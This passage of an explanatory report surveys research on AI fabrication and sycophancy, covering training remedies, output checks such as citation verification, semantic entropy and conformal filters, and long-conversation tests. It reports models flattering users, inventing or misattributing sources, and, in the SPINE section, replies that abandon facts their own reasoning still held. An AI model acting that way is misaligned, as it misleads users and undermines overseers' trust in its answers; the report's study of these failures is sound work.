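GPT-5.2, the newest of the three, made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 made only 27% fewer than GPT-5. The last column matters more to someone who relies on a whole answer, because a response contains many claims and one major error can spoil it. About one response in 17 from GPT-5.2 still contained a major error.

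Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that fabrication and sycophancy are "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but rates the model below its more capable recent models on alignment overall. One of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, had the best results of any Claude model to that date on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card.

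A model can improve on its developer's tests and still fail often elsewhere. Sonnet 5, for instance, was the model that adopted most of users' suggestions, right or wrong, in the comparison by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. OpenAI warned in a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Separating the truth from the user's opinion

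In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues developed an early remedy for sycophancy. They took questions with known answers, attached randomly chosen opinions from invented users, and trained models to give the correct answer whatever the user thought. For example, a model might see the same film review twice, with one user who considers it positive and another who considers it negative, while the target answer stays the same. The researchers left out questions the model couldn't already answer, because training on those could teach it to guess.

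*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) repeated the method on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, using 800 true-or-false questions. Adding a user's opinion changed about 24% of the model's answers to 100 test questions before training, and 1% afterwards. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose by 22 percentage points, and accuracy without an opinion did not fall.

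This is a strong result for a method that needs few resources, but it requires questions with known answers, so it can't directly teach a model when praise for a poem is excessive. Filtering existing training data instead is also hard. For OLMo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that filtering failed unless it removed a large part of the dataset.

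### Penalising agreement

Where a biased reward model is making sycophancy worse, a developer can correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = reward − *λ* × agreement

Here agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example of amplification, setting *λ* to 0.5 cancels the agreeable answer's advantage, so the chance of agreement stays at 50% instead of rising to 88%.

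When there are many possible answers, the smallest sufficient penalty is

*λ* = *k* × ln(*M*<sub>agree</sub> ÷ *M*<sub>correct</sub>)

or zero if that is negative. The constant *k* is the existing penalty for drifting away from the original model, and each *M* is the average of e^(reward ÷ *k*) over the original model's agreeing or correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. Calculating *λ* for every question would cost too much, so in practice a developer would use one value throughout, which prevents an increase only on average.

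The correction doesn't remove sycophancy that a model had before training on ratings. A model that already agreed with half of all false beliefs would continue to do so. This is a serious limit, because many models give way to users before that training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that work on remedies often assumes the training causes sycophancy.

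To apply the penalty, the developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know that the user is wrong. Agreement can be subtle, as when a model mentions only the facts that support the user's view, and the penalty may teach the model forms of agreement that the detector misses. Penalising all agreement would push the model to contradict users who are right.

Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who measured sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted that measure from the model's scores. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then produced less sycophantic answers. This supports the basic idea, but Papadatos and Freedman didn't test whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of ordinary training than a cruder penalty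 does.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy without telling the model which answers were correct. They adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys with no answer key. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

For each true-or-false question, the model saw a user's opinion and produced 64 responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The reward had two parts:

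- An answer earned the logarithm of its actual share of the responses divided by its predicted share.
- A prediction earned more the closer it came to the actual shares.

Suppose the user says "false", 60% of the responses say "true", and every response predicted that 50% would. A "true" answer gets a reward of ln(0.6/0.5), or +0.18, and a "false" answer gets ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, so training makes "true" more likely. If all 64 responses agree with the user and predict that they will, each gets a reward of zero, so blind agreement has no lasting reward.

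The same rule would favour the user's opinion if 60% of responses had followed it and the predictions were still at 50%. Rewarding accurate predictions is meant to prevent this by moving the predictions towards 60%, which removes the bonus. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, once predictions are accurate and the group is very large, an answer that simply follows the user earns less on average than one that reports the model's own view. The proof assumes that the responses behave like rational survey respondents, and it doesn't establish that training will reduce sycophancy.

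On SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with an opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without one fell by a statistically insignificant 2 points. Results were weaker on four other small models. Sycophancy fell on Phi-3, but only with a hand-picked checkpoint, and did not change significantly on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In a separate test with repeated pressure, all five models held their positions longer, and the increase was significant for three of them.

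The method used about 80 times as much computation as the synthetic-data method and did slightly worse on SmolLM3-3B. It could be useful where nobody has the correct answers, but it can only bring out what the model already represents as true. If that is false, the reward will help preserve the error.

The experiments also cast doubt on the explanation. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full reward, and Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why. When they rewarded only the answers, the model ended up giving nearly the same answer to everything, and its accuracy on the balanced set of questions fell to about 50%. Yet in one version of the test it appeared far less sycophantic, because an opinion could no longer change its answer. Each experiment ran only once.

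### Retraining a few neurons

Another approach changes only the parts of a network most closely associated with sycophancy, in the hope of leaving other abilities alone. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of two Gemma 2 models into separate features. They trained a simple classifier to identify the features that accompanied sycophantic replies, and traced those features to about 3% of the neurons in the layers they examined. They then froze the rest of the network and trained those neurons on examples in which the user stated a false belief and the reply did not agree with it.

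The table compares this method with the synthetic-data method on the same models. The percentages show how often a model preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion. In the last row, a higher score means the model accepted delusional statements more readily.

| | 2B: before | 2B: synthetic data | 2B: neurons | 9B: before | 9B: synthetic data | 9B: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on language research | 91% | 49% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 83% |
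| Opinions on philosophy | 90% | 80% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 61% |
| Opinions on politics | 50% | 49% | 80% | 74% | 75% | 86% |
| Acceptance of delusions (score) | 2.90 | 3.52 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.55 | 3.43 |

Retraining the neurons made both models agree less with users' opinions on language research and philosophy. It also made both models more sycophantic about politics and more accepting of delusions. O'Brien and colleagues list the political test among their improvements, but in their own figures both models did worse on it. Results near 50% are also hard to interpret, because a model that chose between two answers at random would score the same as one that ignored the user's opinion and judged the question on its merits.

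The synthetic-data method worked on one test for the smaller model and hardly affected the opinion tests for the larger one, despite its success on SmolLM3-3B. A developer therefore can't assume that a remedy that worked on one model will work on a new one, even from the same family.

### Rejecting valid corrections

The opposite failure to sycophancy is keeping a wrong answer when the user has good evidence against it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both failures in four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, they objected without evidence and counted how often the model abandoned it. When the first answer was wrong, they supplied a note with relevant evidence and counted how often the model corrected it.

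The models were then trained to keep correct answers under pressure. On EX-FEVER, a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave way to baseless objections 32.9 percentage points less often. But it accepted valid evidence 53.7 points less often when the evidence was presented as a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when it was presented as the user's own claim.

The gain and the loss almost cancel out. The model's first answer was right on about 63 of every 100 questions. If every right answer were followed by a baseless objection and every wrong one by the reference note, the training would save about 21 right answers and lose about 20 corrections per 100 questions. The model's first answers also became 7 points less accurate, so the training probably did more harm than good on this test, although a standard sycophancy test would have shown only the improvement.

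This trade-off didn't appear on PopQA, a test about less famous people and things, where the same training made the same model better at both skills. Ma and colleagues also trained each model on both skills together, which solved the problem on EX-FEVER. But this joint training failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. It worked worst on Qwen3 8B, which had given in least before training, so training designed for a very sycophantic model may harm one that is already fairly firm.

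Part of the difficulty is that sycophancy and self-correction use many of the same neurons, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also found in other models. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model can't finish its reasoning. When it has room to reason, the two can be separated, and pushback leads to more self-correction than sycophancy. So some of the trade-off seen in tests that demand short answers may disappear in ordinary use.

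Commercial developers have noticed that efforts to reduce sycophancy can go too far. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is less sycophantic, but adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. A model that objects to every plan is no more useful than one that praises every plan, because the user learns little from either about whether a particular plan is good.

### How well the gains carry over

Abstention training carries over reasonably well between sets of factual questions. Wei and colleagues trained their models on one of four question collections, and wrong answers fell on all four. When Llama answered without documents, its wrong answers fell by 63% on new questions from the training collection and by 37% to 75% on the others. All of these tests have short answers that a checker can mark as right, wrong or abstaining, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model writing a long report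 would leave out one doubtful date and keep the rest.

How well training reduces sycophancy can depend on the wording of the instructions. Mytsyk and colleagues also tested pinpoint tuning, which retrains only the 32 attention heads (components that pass information between words) most responsible for sycophancy. With the instructions used in training, only 3% of answers changed when the user gave an opinion. When the instructions also asked for a percentage prediction, 19% changed, and accuracy was 12 to 15 points lower than before training. The synthetic-data and truth-serum methods worked with both sets of instructions.

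*Pressure, What Pressure?* by Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) reports the most informative test of carry-over. They trained models on questions that came with one of two passages supporting opposite answers, while a supposed authority always backed the same answer. The five-part reward favoured answers that followed the passage, stayed close to what the model had said without pressure, took a clear position and were factually correct, and it penalised vague agreement. A model that always resisted the authority would lose points when the passage supported the authority's view, so the design discourages stubbornness as well as sycophancy.

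The models were then tested on forms of pressure that the training hadn't included. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B's sycophancy rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, and four other models improved by a similar amount. The training did carry over to this kind of pressure, but all five models still had rates above 50%. Asking "Are you sure?" had rarely changed these models' answers even before training, so there was little room for improvement.

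On ELEPHANT, the test of flattery in personal advice, the models improved by 11 to 18 points on excessive validation and indirectness, but they did not get better at challenging a user's framing of a problem or judging moral conflicts consistently. Mohsin and colleagues explain that both of these require questioning a premise, whereas the training taught the models to resist authority.

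## What can checks around the model catch?

Even after training, models still invent some facts and give way to some users, so companies add checks before and after the model answers. These checks are good at catching invented sources, and they catch many answers that the model is unsure of. They often miss errors that the model repeats every time and real sources that don't support the claim. Most can't detect sycophancy because they examine a single answer, and sycophancy may only be visible when that answer is compared with the one a user with a different view would get.

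### Instructions and rewording

The simplest check is an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested such an instruction on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions. Ten could be answered from the accompanying text. On the other 40, the models should have abstained because the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory. The instruction cut unsupported answers from 30% of questions to none for GPT-4o, and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o also abstained on one of the ten answerable questions.

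How well an instruction works depends on the model. On another 100 questions with no accompanying text, GPT-4o abstained every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained only 62 times.

The wording of a user's question also affects how accurately models answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein put 42,608 factual questions to 14 open models in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (October 2026). They asked each question with no user opinion, with a correct one and with a wrong one, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways. Average accuracy was 57% without an opinion and fell to 28% when the user wrote "We think the answer is X", where X was wrong, and asked what "we" think. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points.

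Claims of expertise, threats to grade the reply and pleas not to disappoint the user made little difference. Within each of these groups, accuracy varied by at most two points between phrasings. Saying the answer was for a very important project also changed little, so an operator shouldn't expect much from warnings about the stakes. The "we" result is less certain because, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge, this phrasing may turn the question into a request to continue a scene.

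An operator could remove the user's opinion before the question reaches the model. Removing a wrong opinion would return accuracy to 57% but no higher, since rewording can't supply a fact the model lacks. It would do harm to remove correct opinions, which led the models to fix about 53% of their wrong answers.

Another check is to ask the same question in several wordings and see whether the answer changes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist when the wording changes from errors that don't. Existing methods had much more trouble detecting and correcting the persistent ones, so rewording mostly exposes the errors that are easier to fix.

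### Retrieval

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. But the search may miss the right passage, and the model may misread those it gets.

The best-known test of commercial products is now dated. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three research tools between March and May of that year. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third.

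Ask Practical Law AI looked about as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it gave an incomplete answer or no answer to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers contained hallucinations. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to include an error.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held. Lexis+ AI, when asked for notable opinions by the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten, offered a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because a reader has to open and understand the source to notice them.

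LexisNexis has since released a new version, so these percentages can't describe today's products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that each evaluation covers the tools at only one point in time. But the underlying problem remains. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, though one case can't show how often the tool errs.

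Newer models with web search make similar mistakes in medicine. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics, with 8,050 references in total. GPT-5.5 got 11.5% of its references wrong, compared with 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the faulty references were entirely invented. In 77% of the faulty references, the model gave a valid identifier that belonged to a different article.

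Retrieval can also make answers worse when the documents are wrong. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws amend, extend or repeal one another. They tested models without documents, with the correct documents and with documents they had altered to suggest a wrong answer, for example by changing a date. The table shows the models' accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%.

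| | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The two stronger models gained more from good documents than Llama did and lost far more from bad ones, even though the prompt let them ignore text that seemed misleading. Ordinary search errors are rarely this misleading, so the loss in normal use should be smaller. But a few bad passages may be enough to make a model do worse than it would with no documents. When Molfetta and colleagues altered only a fifth of the text, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS scored about 36%, compared with 54% without documents.

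A model should usually trust the documents it retrieves, since that is the purpose of retrieval. Much of the protection therefore has to come from maintaining the collection, for instance by removing repealed laws and outdated manuals.

### Checking citations

Software can check whether a source exists by looking up its identifier and comparing the title and authors on record with those in the citation. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of biomedical papers, applied this method to 97.1 million references. It left out another 23% of the references it found, mostly to books, websites and reports, because they had no identifier in the PubMed database.

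This comparison works well on mismatched identifiers. Yesil Science reports that an automated checker in the cardiology study caught 60 of 62 faulty references and wrongly flagged about three of 208 good ones. But a perfect match doesn't show that the source supports the claim. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of the model's references to orthopaedic research had fully correct details. Because some of those sources may not support the claims, it treats that figure as an upper limit on the share a doctor could rely on.

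Legal citations are harder to check because no free database covers all US court decisions. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted five kinds of error, from nonexistent cases to misstated rulings, into excerpts from legal briefs. They had models look for the errors using web search and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions.

About a quarter of the citations in the collection contained an error. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found fewer of the errors (63%), but 76% of its flags were correct.

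Missing records caused many of the false alarms. Of 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. People who represent themselves in court would suffer most, because they rarely have access to the commercial databases that could confirm a genuine citation.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a passage of legal writing and the text it cited, and asked whether the cited text supported the passage. The models noticed 93% to 100% of the time when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. When Verma changed only the page number, they noticed 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

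Some of these apparent misses may be correct, because a neighbouring page can support the same claim. But legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 84% to 88% of a small sample, so this can't explain most of the misses. The models seem to check only whether the page is about the right dispute, not whether it supports the claim.

### Comparing repeated answers

When no trusted source is available, a system can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A model asked repeatedly what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

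Semantic entropy measures this kind of variation. The system samples, say, ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all the groups. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of eight to two gives 0.50, and a split of five, three and two gives 1.03. The system flags answers above a chosen level.

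On models from 2023, this method gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simpler measure that treated every difference in wording as a disagreement did so 69% of the time. But Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, and they warn that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

This limitation appears to matter more with newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested the standard method on seven sets of questions. With GPT-5.4, it ranked wrong answers above right ones only 48% to 62% of the time, which is close to useless. Across the models they tested, all the samples fell into a single group for between 39% and 99% of wrong answers, depending on the set of questions.

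Repeated errors are only part of the reason. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical similarity score, which can group two answers together even if they differ in a date or an amount. On financial summaries, a version that measured degrees of similarity without grouping answers reached 75%, compared with 49% for the standard method. The sampled answers probably did differ, but the grouping hid the differences. Before using semantic entropy to check figures, it would therefore help to test whether it separates answers that differ only in the year, such as 2021 and 2022.

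### Reading the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is right. The developer trains it on questions with known answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that probes need less computation than repeated sampling because they don't require extra answers. The paper also cites evidence that models represent whether a question is answerable even when they go on to invent an answer. This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' findings about the components that govern abstention.

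Because a probe learns from examples of wrong answers, it can in principle detect errors that a model keeps repeating. But it can also learn features specific to its training questions. When Farquhar and colleagues tested a simple probe, it rated wrong answers as more suspect than right ones 69% of the time, compared with 79% for semantic entropy. It did worse on types of question it hadn't been trained on. A hospital that trained a probe on questions about common diseases would have little reason to trust it on rare ones.

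Another obstacle is that companies using a commercial model through the developer's interface generally can't see its internal activity, so they can use such a probe only if the developer offers one.

### A second model as judge

A system can also give another model the question, the answer and any sources, and ask it to judge the answer. This is more flexible than a database lookup because the judge can read free text and explain its decision. Verma's test is an example, and the explanations show how judges fail.

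In one case, GPT-5 was asked whether a page supported a quoted rule that courts must read statements in context. The page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed a made-up sentence to the page. For roughly two-thirds of the wrong page numbers it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly stated something it did not. A reviewer who read only these explanations would be more confident in a bad citation.

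An ordinary text search could have caught many of these errors without a language model. In 92% of the missed examples that included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. But such a search would also flag genuine quotations that a lawyer had shortened or altered with brackets.

Verma also tried stricter instructions that told the judges to check the page itself and not to accept a citation just because its topic matched. The table shows results on court opinions for three of the models.

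| | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary instructions | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict instructions | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, ordinary instructions | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, strict instructions | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary instructions | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o, strict instructions | 77.5% | 49.3% |

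GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages with either set of instructions, but mainly because it tended to reject citations whether they were right or wrong. With strict instructions, it rejected half of the good citations. The strict instructions helped Claude Opus 4.6 and made it reject few additional good citations, but it still missed almost half of the wrong pages. A company that chose its judge by the share of errors caught would pick GPT-4o, which is the worst of the three for its reviewers.

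### Gates and conformal filters

The previous checks produce a score or a verdict, and a gate turns this into a decision to show the answer or block it. Hintsanen's gate combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

support deficit = 1 − (agreement + stability + coverage) ÷ 3

Agreement is the share of three repeated answers that match the majority. Stability is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and coverage is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55.

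On the 50 questions, the gate never blocked an answer to an answerable question, but by itself it only reduced GPT-4o's unsupported answers from 30% to 18%. Most of the remaining failures occurred when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o picked one and repeated it consistently, and the gate let seven out of ten such answers through. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases are 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for stability and 0.26 for coverage, which together give a deficit of 0.54, just low enough to pass.

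The instruction to abstain caught the contradictions that the gate missed. The gate was more useful for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the 100 questions without text, adding the gate to the instruction raised abstention from 62% to 100%. That test counted every answer as a failure, even a correct one from memory, so its result applies only to systems that must answer from documents. The main test had only ten questions of each type, so its percentages are rough.

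Hintsanen chose the cut-off of 0.55, whereas a conformal filter calculates its cut-off from past answers so that the filtered answers meet a chosen error rate. The developer splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score, such as the share of repeated answers that also contain it. The filter then deletes the claims that score below the cut-off.

Suppose experts have marked every claim in 99 past answers as true or false, and the developer wants at most 10% of filtered answers to contain a false claim. For each past answer, the developer notes the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if it has none. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would remove all the false claims from that answer. The developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the cut-off for new answers.

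This works because a new answer from the same mix is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its highest-scoring false claim therefore has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the cut-off, in which case the filter deletes every false claim. For *n* past answers and an allowed error rate *α*, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the answer is still useful, because an answer with every claim deleted counts as free of error. If the model often gives false claims high scores, the cut-off will be high and the filter will delete many true claims too.

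The 10% limit is also an average over all questions. If 5% of a law firm's questions concern immigration, the filter could leave a falsehood in every immigration answer and still meet the limit.

The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble past ones. If the firm took on many more immigration cases, the mix of questions would change and the 10% limit would no longer apply. A cut-off based on plain questions also would not guarantee that limit for users who add a wrong answer of their own.

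### What a filter leaves behind

A filter's value depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A check catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 10% of the right ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Passed | 5 | 855 | 860 |

The error rate among the answers that pass falls from 5% to about 0.6%. But someone has to review the 140 flagged answers, about two-thirds of which are correct. If the system blocks them all instead, it removes 95 correct answers to stop 45 wrong ones.

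When a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms are false. If 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same check would flag 108 answers, only 9 of them wrong. A reviewer who finds that eleven out of twelve alarms are false may stop taking them seriously.

If a second check of the same quality made mistakes unrelated to those of the first, it would catch 4.5 of the five remaining errors on average and leave about one wrong answer in 1,500. It would also flag about 85 more right answers.

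But the five errors got past the first check for a reason, such as the model stating them confidently every time, so a second check that also looks for signs of doubt will probably miss them too. If it catches only one of the five, four wrong answers remain, and the reviewer may have 85 more false alarms to deal with.

Pawar and colleagues found evidence of such shared mistakes when they compared semantic entropy with a check based on the probabilities that a model gives to the individual words of its answer. The second check found some errors that semantic entropy missed. But depending on the questions, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers for which all the samples agreed also showed less word-level uncertainty than a typical right answer, so both checks would miss them.

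Combining the two signals in a trained classifier gave the best or joint-best result in 11 of 26 comparisons and came close in most of the others, so combining related checks can still help. Adding a check that uses different information should usually help more. For example, a database lookup can show that a case does not exist, however confidently the model cites it. A second language model is less independent than it looks, because it may have learned the same misconception from the same public text.

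### Why sycophancy is harder to filter

Suppose a user says they are excited about a business plan and asks for comments, and the model replies with four accurate points in its favour. The answer passes every check for fabrication, because its sources exist and support its claims, and ten repeated answers would probably agree. The flattery becomes visible only if the model gives a user who doubts the same plan four equally accurate points against it.

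Checks that look for doubt may work less well when the user states an opinion. On the hardest questions in Seo and colleagues' study, a wrong opinion from the user raised the probability that models assigned to the words of their answers by about 6% on average. Models also abandoned correct answers most readily on these questions. A check based on word probabilities would therefore indicate more confidence when the answers had become less reliable.

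Testers can detect flattery with paired prompts, asking the same question twice, changing only the user's view, and comparing the answers. In Seo and colleagues' version, a wrong opinion from the user overturned 19.5% of the models' correct answers, averaged over nine topics. A chat service could similarly rerun each question without the user's opinion and flag any change in the answer. This would roughly double the cost of answering.

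Some flagged changes would be corrections, though. Suppose a model with these average rates answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly when it sees no opinion, and users are right half the time whether or not the model is. Stating their opinions would turn about 7 right answers into wrong ones and about 12 wrong answers into right ones. A filter that always restored the original answer would therefore undo more corrections than errors. If users were right only one time in five, their opinions would make about 10 right answers wrong and about 7 wrong answers right, so the same filter would help slightly. The paired prompt can show that the answers differ, but the system still needs a source or a person to determine which is right.

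For advice, the same method can expose inconsistency, as ELEPHANT did by telling disputes from both sides. This is harder during a live conversation because the user's view affects the story itself, including which events they mention and who they say started the argument. Software that rewrites the story may also change the facts, which could justify a different answer.

Feedback on a user's work is easier to test. The system can submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the assessments. Because the essay is identical, a consistent difference in praise must come from the stated author. Running each version a few times would show how much the assessment varies by chance.

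## Do the safeguards hold in long conversations and after updates?

Most tests of fabrication and sycophancy use a single question, sometimes followed by one objection. Real conversations are often longer, and current models that resist a short challenge often give way to a user who keeps arguing. An assistant may also store information about the user between conversations. The supplier can change the model at any time, and at least one commercial model's behaviour reversed within two months while its name stayed the same.

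Length alone makes a failure more likely. If 0.5% of replies contain a serious error and the errors are independent, a conversation of 20 replies has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. Each reply also depends on the conversation before it, including the user's mistakes and the model's concessions, so an error rate measured on single questions may not apply to the twentieth reply.

### Arguing for 25 turns

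*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests models against a simulated user who is wrong and never concedes. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user, who opens with a question that contains a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. After each reply, the user writes a one-sentence challenge with a new argument, using one of 24 tactics. Claude Sonnet 5 also judges every reply, scoring it from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (collapse), where collapse means that the model states the false assumption as a general truth, without conditions. The conversation ends when the model collapses or after 25 turns.

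The table shows the share of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed. The prompts were 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype was true.

| | Facts, by turn 5 | Facts, by turn 10 | Facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
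| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The factual figures include two to eight questions per model on which the first reply did not state the correct position. Those failures reflect ignorance rather than sycophancy, but excluding them changes little. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, gave up 63 of the 98 correct positions it started with. Three small versions of OLMo 3 also collapsed more often as conversations went on.

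Many of the failures came late, which matters more than the rise in the cumulative rate, since that rate can't fall. GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes in a five-turn test, but it had endorsed 20 of the 100 by turn 25. On facts, it lost about 6% of its remaining correct positions per turn up to turn 10 and about 3% per turn after that. Persistence may therefore work on this model mainly by giving it more chances to fail, although the weakest positions would fall first, which could hide some weakening of its resistance over time. Gemini, by contrast, still held 49 correct positions after turn 5 but lost 42 of them in the next five turns.

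The simulated user's arguments mattered as well as the length of the conversation. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with four pre-written challenges, DeepSeek's collapse rate on facts by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. This may help explain why Queen and Zou found that short, standard challenges now rarely make models abandon right answers. But short challenges still work in some tests. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November report from UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models all gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give results for each model, so readers can't see how the assistant they use behaved.

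Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic. The model's position weakened on 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, so Tang and colleagues could check whether the reasoning still contained the correct position when the reply abandoned it. On facts, it did in 83% of the collapses they could examine for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in half of those for Claude. On stereotypes, the figures were 87% for Gemini, 84% for DeepSeek and 65% for Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

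These cases don't look like persuasion, so they fit poorly with Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's idea that models give way because they treat the user's claim as strong evidence. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model chooses to please the user, but this goes further than their evidence. The reasoning shows that the correct fact was available, but not why the reply omitted it. An operator who can read the reasoning could still catch many of these failures, though only about half of Claude's failures on facts.

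The test is harsher than most real conversations, since few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. It is more like a conversation with someone who has a fixed false belief about their health or a legal dispute. The judge agreed with a human on 88 of 100 sampled replies, but Claude's results may be biased because Claude was judging itself. The strict definition of collapse also misses some harm. One reply advised a user to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, but it didn't count as a collapse because it never stated the stereotype as true.

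### Why repeating a falsehood looks less effective

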